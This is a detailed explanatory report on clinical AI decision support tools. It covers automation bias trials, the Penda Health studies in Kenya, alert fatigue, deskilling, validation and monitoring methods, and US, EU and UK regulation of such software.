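Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them could consult answers from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got error-free answers, while the other half got answers into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

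Reviewers scored each doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which answers the doctor had received. The average score was 84.9% with error-free answers and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free answers and 76.1% with flawed ones.

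These averages include three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the share of correct first choices in the other three fell from about 90% to about 62%. Most doctors would then have reached the right diagnosis despite the wrong advice. Some may never have seen that advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

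The trial had no group without AI, so automation bias may not explain the whole gap. Doctors shown flawed answers also went without the help that the other group got from correct ones. A doctor who ignored every flawed answer and worked alone might have scored just as badly on those cases.

Wrong advice from a model can make clinicians less accurate than they would be alone. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found this in a study published in *JAMA* in 2023, which used a conventional model instead of a generative one. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Accuracy was 73% without the model and fell by 11 percentage points when clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased version. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction helped little, and accuracy still fell by 9 points.

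Errors are usually much rarer in practice than in these experiments. At the rate in OpenAI's evaluation, described earlier, a doctor who read 30 answers a day would see an unsafe one about every four days. People are generally worse at spotting rare problems than common ones, so the Pakistani trial may overestimate the share of errors doctors would catch in ordinary work.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a possible remedy. In the trial, 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Each rating averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. The doctors who saw this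 information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The benefit may be smaller for errors that a model makes by itself. Other language models can probably recognise a mistake that researchers inserted into an otherwise good answer. But if ChatGPT overlooked a rare disease because its training text seldom mentioned it, the other three models might overlook it too, and a green light would then make the wrong answer more convincing.

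### Forty thousand visits in Nairobi

The largest study of a language model that checks clinicians' work took place at Penda Health, a group of primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, treat most of Penda's patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, AI Consult. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to receive it.

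AI Consult sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis or prescription. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert stops the clinician from continuing until they acknowledge it, but they can keep their original decision.

A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know about the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives the results for the seven-week main study period. The last two columns are calculated from the relative reduction and the number of visits per error avoided.

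| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 | 57% | 49% |

The reductions are worthwhile, but the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement about what counted as an error was only modestly better than chance.

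They also judged the care from the written record. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. A clinician who asked the right questions but recorded few of the answers would appear to have made more errors than one who recorded them all, so some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the care. The median visit was also longer, at 16.4 minutes for clinicians who had the tool and 13.0 for the others.

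OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyze and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. The study used random assignment and the raters did not know about the tool, which limits how far the company's involvement could have influenced the results. Still, an independent repeat was clearly desirable.

The study also shows why fewer errors may not mean healthier patients. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real reduction in errors might hardly change the percentage who don't feel better.

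### A trial that measured patients' outcomes

A second team ran a trial of a similar version of the tool at Penda's clinics from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial.

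The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing more advanced care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group.

Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians reversed the direction of the estimate. The odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or with none. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from any software. They report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

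An expert panel again rated the AI group's records higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. But the tool made no clear difference to whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, diagnosed high blood pressure or recognised malnutrition in children. The University of Birmingham announced the result under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, which fits the panel's ratings better than the main outcome.

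The findings may not apply to patients like the 63-year-old woman. Most patients in the trial had fevers or infections, and only 1.5% were over 55. The researchers also note that Penda already audits its clinicians regularly, so the tool might help more in clinics with weaker supervision.

### Good advice that clinicians ignore

The trial's most useful evidence on oversight comes from 1,000 red alerts that the panel examined individually. The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in only 284 cases.

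In most of the 716 unjustified choices, the clinician must have rejected good advice at least in part. At most 82 of the choices could have concerned neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 concerned safe advice. Even if every case of full compliance were among those 634, clinicians rejected some or all of a safe recommendation without good reason in at least 439 cases. Automation bias is therefore only part of the problem, at least when the software interrupts clinicians to criticise a decision they have already made.

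In the earlier Penda study, at first 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, even though only clinicians in the AI group could see the alerts. Korom and colleagues report that Penda responded with training, weekly coaching and scores that showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The proportion then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. In its first month, before these measures, the tool had little effect on treatment errors.

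Such scores could weaken a clinician's authority to disagree. Even a justified refusal leaves an alert unresolved, so a clinician could improve their ranking by accepting every alert. That would probably be a mistake. In Penda's data, the physician panel found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final alert about the diagnosis was red, so more than half of these alerts had no matching error. The panel also found an error in 21% of visits where the final signal about the diagnosis was green.

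### How many false alarms a ward can bear

False alarms give clinicians a good reason to stop paying attention. The number of false alarms for each true one is

(1 − π)(1 − specificity) / (π × sensitivity)

where π is the share of assessments that precede the event. A hypothetical ward has 33 patients, and a model scores each of them once a day for signs of a dangerous deterioration. That is about 1,000 scores a month. If ten of them precede a deterioration, π is 1%. The table shows three possible thresholds and assumes that a nurse needs five minutes to check each alert.

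| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alarms | False alarms per true alert | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% | 9 | 198 | 22 | 17 |
| Middle | 70% | 93% | 7 | 69 | 10 | 6 |
| High | 40% | 99% | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 |

Nurses could find more cases at the middle threshold than at the low one, even though the low threshold misses only one of the ten. If the volume of alerts at the low threshold led nurses to check only half of them, they would find 4.5 cases on average. At the middle threshold, nurses who checked 90% of the alerts would find 6.3. These response rates are invented. A hospital therefore needs to measure both the model's sensitivity and how staff respond to alerts at a given threshold. Epic's first sepsis model for adults, described earlier, produced about seven false alarms for each true one at the threshold that the Michigan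 team studied.

This loss of attention, known as alert fatigue, is much older than generative AI. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides were reasonable, for example when the patient had already taken the two drugs together without trouble. But clinicians who get used to dismissing pointless warnings may also dismiss an important one.

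Penda worked hard on this problem. An early version of AI Consult raised red alerts whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. Asking for this history was medically reasonable, but meeting every request would have changed the clinicians' way of working too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. In another early version, acknowledging one alert could trigger the next. After Penda fixed both problems, 45% of visits in the AI group still triggered a red alert at the first check of at least one section, which would be nine visits a day for a clinician with 20 patients.

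### Before or after the clinician decides

In some designs, clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's, which preserves an independent opinion and makes any disagreement visible. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial of a version of GPT-4 that researchers had set up to work with doctors on a diagnosis. In one arrangement the model gave its opinion first, and in the other the doctor did. In both, the model then summarised where the two agreed and differed.

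Doctors scored 85% on average when the model answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% for those with only conventional resources. The 3-point difference could be due to chance. Because the model scored 90% by itself, the trial mostly shows how well doctors follow good advice. Answering before the model does should help doctors most when its advice is wrong, but testing that would require repeating the trial with deliberate errors in the advice.

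AI Consult also runs after the clinician has made a decision, and alerts them only if it finds a problem. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda therefore moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the record.

A model can also abstain from making a prediction, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest for patients unlike those in the training data. This removes some of the least reliable predictions, but the screen has to show clearly that the model has made no assessment. If the software just showed no alert, a nurse could take that to mean the patient was at low risk. Abstention also means that clinicians get no help from the model with the most unusual patients, for whom they most need their own skills.

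A second reviewer helps only to the extent that they work independently of the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, 9% of errors will get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and so misses 60% of the errors the first missed, 18% will get past both.

Drafts for patients are a particular risk because the clinician starts with a finished text. In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues published a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors. Each error got past at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. For a message about the 63-year-old woman's blood count, the software could show all five years of results beside the draft, so that the doctor would see the fall without searching for it. Hospitals could also measure how many errors their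 staff catch by inserting known errors into a small sample of drafts and removing any that remained before the messages went out.

### Would the model do better alone?

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

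If a model scores 92% alone and 76% with a doctor in charge, the doctor may be making the results worse. Medical Economics cites further support for this view, including a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. It also reports that people often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that highly trained experts are the most likely to do so.

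Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If a model is right with probability a, the doctor corrects a share c of its wrong answers and replaces a share w of its right answers with wrong ones, then review changes accuracy by

(1 − a) × c − a × w

If a model is right 70% of the time, a doctor who corrects half of its errors improves accuracy unless the doctor also changes more than 21% of its right answers to wrong ones. That limit falls to 5.6% when the model is right 90% of the time, and to 1% when it is right 98% of the time. As models improve, doctors have to become much more selective about when to overrule them.

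But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A doctor who changes two of the model's correct answers to harmless wrong ones and catches one missed heart attack lowers the accuracy but may well save a life. The evidence that doctors make models worse is also mixed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided what to do next for patients in five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but spent about two minutes longer on each case. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone.

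Researchers also do not know why GPT-4's advantage disappeared when doctors used it in the diagnostic trial. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test any of the proposed reasons, such as poor prompts or doctors' attachment to their first idea. GPT-4's lead over doctors who used conventional resources is itself imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. The scoring may have favoured GPT-4 too, because it awarded points for writing out the evidence for and against each diagnosis. A language model does this thoroughly every time, while a doctor short of time may leave out points they considered.

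The main limitation of written cases is that they leave out questioning the patient and deciding which answers matter, and no patient suffers if the diagnosis is wrong. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system diagnosed more accurately than generalist physicians and chose cheaper tests. The comparison was a simulation, though requiring the system to request information step by step made it more realistic. In the version of the study Microsoft released in 2025, the physicians could not use search engines or other outside resources, which they would have in a clinic.

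Newer results suggest that AI helps doctors a little on average. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) describes a meta-analysis in which language models slightly improved accuracy. The same site's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a trial of certified diagnostic software that saved time without improving accuracy. No trial described here let a model treat patients unsupervised, so the evidence for removing the doctor comes from written cases and simulations.

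### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on a model for years may become less able to notice when it is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where image-recognition software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced the software. After its introduction, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it.

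The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Looking for growths on a screen also differs from interpreting a blood count. Still, a drop of a fifth among experienced doctors within months is a reason for hospitals to measure how language models affect doctors' skill.

Penda's first study found signs of the opposite. In the AI group, the share of visits in which the model's first check of at least one section was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. That is plausible, because the tool explained each problem. But the study measured this improvement by the same model's ratings, so clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that the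 model rated well. They also still had the tool, so the study could not show how they would perform without it.

Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such tools could erode clinicians' skills, and call for research into designs that prevent this. Penda already has most of what it would need to study the problem, because AI Consult can run in the background and log its alerts without displaying them. Penda could hide the alerts on randomly chosen days, have physicians rate the visits, and compare clinicians who had used the tool for a year with colleagues who never had it.

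## What must be shown before use, and what do regulators require?

Before doctors rely on a model, its developers and the hospital should test it on past patients' records, then on current patients with its output hidden from clinicians, and then by having a few clinicians use it under supervision. If its mistakes could seriously harm patients, a randomised trial should follow. No regulator requires all of these steps for every product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review some software that advises doctors, while the European Union requires an outside assessment of most such software. Great Britain still lets manufacturers certify some of this software themselves. In Utah, a pilot project already uses AI to decide on prescription renewals, with doctors checking its recommendations in the first phase.

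### Tests on past records

The easiest test uses patients who came to the same hospital after those in the training data. It shows whether the model still works after a year or two of changes in drugs, codes and habits, but not whether it would work at other hospitals. The test records may also include information that a model in live use would not yet have. For example, a clerk may enter a diagnosis code a week after a visit but give it the date of the visit. The test would then let the model use that code on the day of the visit, before it was actually in the record.

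External validation tests a model on patients from another place. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that the relevance of the result depends on where the model will be used. Suppose a model from Boston does badly on unusual patients in Chicago. This matters less if only the Boston hospital will use the model, because it can withhold predictions for such patients. It matters more if the Chicago hospital wants to use the model, because these are its own patients. A good result from elsewhere is therefore a reason for a hospital to try a model, but it doesn't replace a local test.

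Papers on either kind of test should follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist of 27 items for studies that develop or evaluate prediction models. Its items include how many patients had the outcome and how the researchers handled missing data. TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, adapts the checklist to language models and adds details such as the prompts and the model version. Both are standards for reporting, so following them doesn't show that a model is good.

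Many products never get much further than this stage. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad found that the evidence for many uses of AI in clinical laboratories comes mostly from retrospective or internal studies, and that studies of live use are less common.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on live patients but the people treating them can't see its output. This exposes faults that tests on old records miss, such as codes entered late, missing results and wrong units. It also shows how many alerts a ward would receive each day. Accuracy is easier to measure at this stage than after deployment, because nobody acts on the predictions and so they can't change the outcomes.

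A silent trial can't show whether clinicians would notice the output, believe it or respond well. It also has to last as long as the period the model predicts over. To check a two-year risk of kidney disease, a hospital would have to wait two years after the last patient joined. A realistic compromise is to run the model silently for a few months to check its inputs and short-term predictions, and to use past records to check its longer-term predictions.

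The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do if the hidden output reveals an emergency, such as a potassium of 7.0 mmol/L that nobody has acted on. Someone outside the treating team could review such cases and phone the ward. This would slightly compromise the trial, but it would be wrong to withhold the warning.

### From a few clinicians to a randomised trial

The first clinicians to see the software's predictions should be a small, trained group under close supervision. Under DECIDE-AI, the 2022 reporting standard for this stage, researchers should report who the users were and how they were trained, how often they disagreed with the software, any errors and harms, and any changes to the software during the study. This stage can reveal a confusing screen or an alert that everyone ignores, but it is too small to show that a tool is safe. After 300 uses without serious harm, the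 true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1%.

Only a randomised trial can reliably show that patients do better. With the same error rates as in the audit formula given earlier, the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who have a bad outcome without and with the tool.

| Bad outcomes without the tool | With the tool | Patients needed in each group |
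|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 73,100 |
| 20% | 18% | 6,000 |

These figures apply when researchers randomise individual patients. In practice, researchers usually randomise clinicians or whole clinics, because a doctor who has learned something from the tool can't forget it when treating a patient in the control group. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information and the trial needs more of them. The number of patients required grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. With 100 patients per clinician and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial needs about twice as many patients.

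A trial tests one version of a tool, and the supplier may have replaced that version by the time the results appear. Requiring a trial would be excessive for a model that only helps a manager plan beds, but reasonable for one that influences who is investigated for cancer.

### When to switch a model off

Before using a model, a hospital should write down its rule for switching the model off and name the person who can apply it. The hospital should stop the model the same day after certain events, such as a change of units in the data feed, a sudden doubling of alerts, or a serious injury that the output contributed to. If accuracy declines gradually, the hospital needs a statistical rule for deciding when to stop.

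Suppose a model predicts 50 readmissions a month. Even if it is right, the actual number will typically vary by about √50, or 7. If its predictions are 20% too high, the hospital will see about 42 readmissions in an average month, a difference that could easily be chance. Over a year, it will see about 500 instead of the predicted 600. A yearly count typically varies by about 24, so this gap of 100 is about four times the typical variation. The rule should therefore use cumulative totals as well as monthly ones.

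The outcomes of a two-year prediction arrive too late to protect the first patients. Until then, the hospital can only monitor the inputs, the spread of scores and any outcomes that appear sooner. It also has to record treatments, because a model that helps patients will start to overestimate their risks, as described earlier. One solution is to keep hiding the output for a small random share of patients. Their outcomes would show whether the model still predicts well and whether seeing its output helps.

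Such monitoring is far from universal. Medical Device Network reports that developers evaluate many AI devices on the US market mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, and that the FDA has asked the industry for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use.

### One model, a thousand diseases

Statisticians have often recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome for an external validation. This is a rough minimum, and newer methods calculate the number for each model. For a disease with one new case per 10,000 people a year, 100 cases require

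100 ÷ (1/10,000) = 1,000,000 person-years

The next table shows how long a hospital group with 500,000 patients would have to collect data.

| New cases a year | Person-years for 100 cases | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 week |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 2 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 20 years |

Checking the predictions separately for a minority group that makes up a tenth of the patients would take ten times as long if the disease were equally common in that group. Epic could collect cases much faster with Cosmos, where about 3,000 of some 300 million patients would develop even the rarest of these diseases each year. But predictions that are accurate on average across Cosmos could still be wrong at a particular hospital.

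Testing many diseases also produces misleading results by chance. If a model were perfectly calibrated for 1,000 diseases and a hospital tested each at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 would look miscalibrated. The same problem affects individual patients. If the software checked a healthy person for all 1,000 diseases with a specificity of 99.5% for each, it would raise five false flags on average. If errors for different diseases were independent, fewer than one healthy person in 100 would receive no false flags.

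The FDA is considering a different approach for generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), the agency suggests that software could be evaluated in a similar way to doctors, whose examiners assess their underlying knowledge and reasoning rather than test them on every situation they might meet.

The comparison is reasonable for some of a language model's skills, such as converting units or recognising an emergency, but less convincing for predicted risks. Curiosity did better than conventional models in some groups of patients and worse in others. Testing a model on a sample of diseases can show how good it usually is, but a doctor needs to know whether it is right about the disease in question.

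It is better to validate an intended use, which specifies the patients, the outcome, the threshold and what the doctor will do. One such use might cover adults aged 50 to 75 who have had no recent bowel investigation. If a patient's predicted two-year risk of bowel cancer reached 3%, the doctor would offer a test for hidden blood in the stool. If one in 1,000 of these adults developed the cancer each year, the hospital could observe 100 cases by following 50,000 of them for two years. The software would then display this prediction and hide the hundreds of others that nobody had checked.

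This leaves out the rare diseases that doctors find hardest to recognise. Developers could include some of them by grouping diseases that call for the same next step. For example, there might never be enough cases to validate a model's predictions for each rare abdominal tumour, but there could be enough to validate its predictions of the combined risk of any tumour that an abdominal CT scan would show.

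### What Epic and its customers have shown

Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic supports using its open-source software, the AI Trust and Assurance Suite, to validate AI tools at each hospital and monitor them afterwards.

The published evidence on Curiosity described so far comes from Epic and its research partners, including Yale. In the Yale study of patients with abdominal pain, Curiosity predicted admissions after a return to the emergency department better than a conventional model did, but Fierce Healthcare notes that the article was preliminary and had not been peer reviewed. The most useful results from the twenty organisations validating Curiosity would be calibration curves, alert counts and results by patient group from each hospital, including any that decided not to use the model.

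Best Care Choices, the related tool that shows how similar patients responded to treatments, is already in use at nearly 60 organisations, according to Fierce Healthcare. The earlier objection about hidden reasons for treatment applies to it, and testing the software on local records can't remove that problem.

### American rules for software that advises doctors

American law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so its makers don't need the FDA's permission to sell it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The law firm Covington lists the four conditions in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic instruments or patterns of measurements. It must work with medical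 information, advise a health professional, and let that professional check the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the advice.

A risk score shown to a doctor can meet all four. One example from the guidance, cited by the law firm AGG in *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, is a score that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established data such as weight, smoking, blood pressure and laboratory results. The same software would be a device if it used unvalidated inputs or predicted an imminent event.

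The rules are less clear on trends in blood tests. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* says that a single test result counts as medical information but repeated measurements count as a pattern, which would make the software a device. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) says that occasional measurements, such as vital signs taken at separate visits, generally don't form a pattern. A model that used the 63-year-old woman's five yearly haemoglobin results could still be exempt under the second reading, but might not be under the first.

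Curiosity would be less likely to meet the last condition. A doctor can read its simulated trajectories, but they don't explain why the model rates a disease as likely. Covington notes that the FDA wants recommendations to rest on well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines, and that its guidance doesn't address tools that rely on proprietary algorithms or new kinds of data. On a plain reading, many of Curiosity's risk scores would be devices, though the guidance doesn't settle the question. A language model that quoted a guideline and the relevant results would be more likely to qualify for the exemption.

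The January 2026 revision relaxed the rules in some ways. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt. It doesn't define when only one recommendation is appropriate. The FDA also removed a discussion of automation bias, and a day later withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Software for urgent decisions still falls outside the exemption, because a doctor may not have time to check its reasoning.

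The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a chatbot that interprets test results for patients doesn't qualify. Whether the chatbot is a medical device depends on its intended use. It probably would be one if it claimed to diagnose anaemia, but probably not if it only gave general information about haemoglobin. Covington notes that the guidance has no new policy for health chatbots and doesn't mention AI.

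### Planned changes and the FDA's August 2026 paper

A manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, American law has also allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will test them, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

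A plan could allow yearly recalibration, for example, if each new version met fixed limits for calibration and AUC, but it couldn't allow a manufacturer to turn a kidney-risk score into a tool that chooses drugs. Language models raise a harder problem because the company that supplies the underlying model may change it without involving the device manufacturer.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking for comments on this and other problems. The paper isn't guidance and doesn't change policy. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a company that helps manufacturers get devices cleared, describes it in detail. The FDA suggests judging a product by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A cardiovascular risk score would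 rank low on independence. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care would count as high-risk, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive.

The manufacturer would first run benchmarks on the finished product to check whether it converts units correctly, whether its answers change when it is run again or given inputs in a different order, and how well it performs in different groups. These benchmarks cover many of the failures described earlier. The manufacturer would then add further evidence depending on the risk, such as data from past patients, a silent trial, tests with actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, or a prospective study. The FDA doesn't expect every product to need a prospective study, and it asks for advice on sample sizes.

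There is little precedent for regulating medical devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported after the paper appeared that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, describes a product called UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two sources may disagree because UpDoc uses a language model to handle conversations but follows a fixed protocol.

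RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, which gave competing advice. The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the coming year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### The European Union and Great Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation does not exempt software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess devices, must review it before sale. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that predicts bowel cancer could therefore need stricter review than software that predicts mild anaemia. If software mainly uses blood test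 results, the EU's separate regulation on laboratory tests may apply instead.

The EU's AI Act also classes AI devices as high-risk if a notified body must assess them. Manufacturers will have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The oversight rules mention automation bias, which the FDA removed from its guidance. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. For uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The medical device rules apply in the meantime.

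Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, based on older EU law. Some diagnostic and decision-support software is in class I, the lowest class, where the manufacturer declares that its own product complies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has said it intends to move much of this software into higher classes. In 2023, it said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that one adapted for medical purposes probably is. Through its AI Airlock programme, the agency works with developers to find out how to test such products. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025.

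The table applies the three regimes to three products.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score shown to a doctor | Exempt if it meets all four conditions, otherwise a device | Device, normally class IIa or higher | Usually a device, sometimes class I |
| Chatbot that explains a patient's results | No exemption for advice to patients; depends on intended use | Device if intended for diagnosis or treatment decisions | Device if intended for a medical purpose |
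| System that issues a treatment decision | Outside the exemption; Utah is testing a limited version | Device, with a higher class for greater possible harm | Device, and a qualified person must still prescribe |

EU medicines law likewise defines a prescription as something a qualified professional issues, so a system that issued prescriptions on its own would face a legal obstacle in Europe even if it passed every device test.

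### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot uses software from Doctronic, a health technology company, to renew existing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The software reviews the patient's prescription history and asks clinical questions, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, after which the software can renew drugs in that class on its own.

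TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) gives the first five months' results. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. So out of every 1,000 requests, the software would have renewed about 65 prescriptions that a doctor would have held back. It referred the other 280 to a doctor, who judged about 87 of those referrals unnecessary.

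Most of those 65 patients would probably have come to no harm. But the doctors based their judgements on information the software had collected, so the results can't show what it failed to ask. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, raises this concern in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. A patient who comes in to renew a prescription may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician would consider whether the drug had caused it.

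A review of 250 prescriptions is also too small to detect rare but serious errors. If the software made one such error in every 1,000 renewals, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be

0.999²⁵⁰ = 78%

The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements to allow a pilot and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A state can waive only its own laws, so the pilot also depends on the federal government not enforcing its own.

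Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The board argued that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and check for side effects and interactions. The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation, and that the software couldn't start a drug or change a treatment. The pilot is therefore a narrow example of an autonomous treatment decision. Choosing a new drug for the 63-year-old woman would be much harder, because the software would have to estimate each drug's effects.

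### Stricter approval or faster access?

Michelle Mello of Stanford urges caution in a commentary on the Utah pilot that TechTarget describes. She finds it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable if its errors injured patients. She also warns that suppliers may be able to change an AI system substantially once it is in use, without the scrutiny it first received.

The history of Epic's first sepsis model for adults supports her concern about relying on checks after release, which protect patients only if someone acts on the findings. Many organisations were still using the model four years after the Michigan team published its poor performance results.

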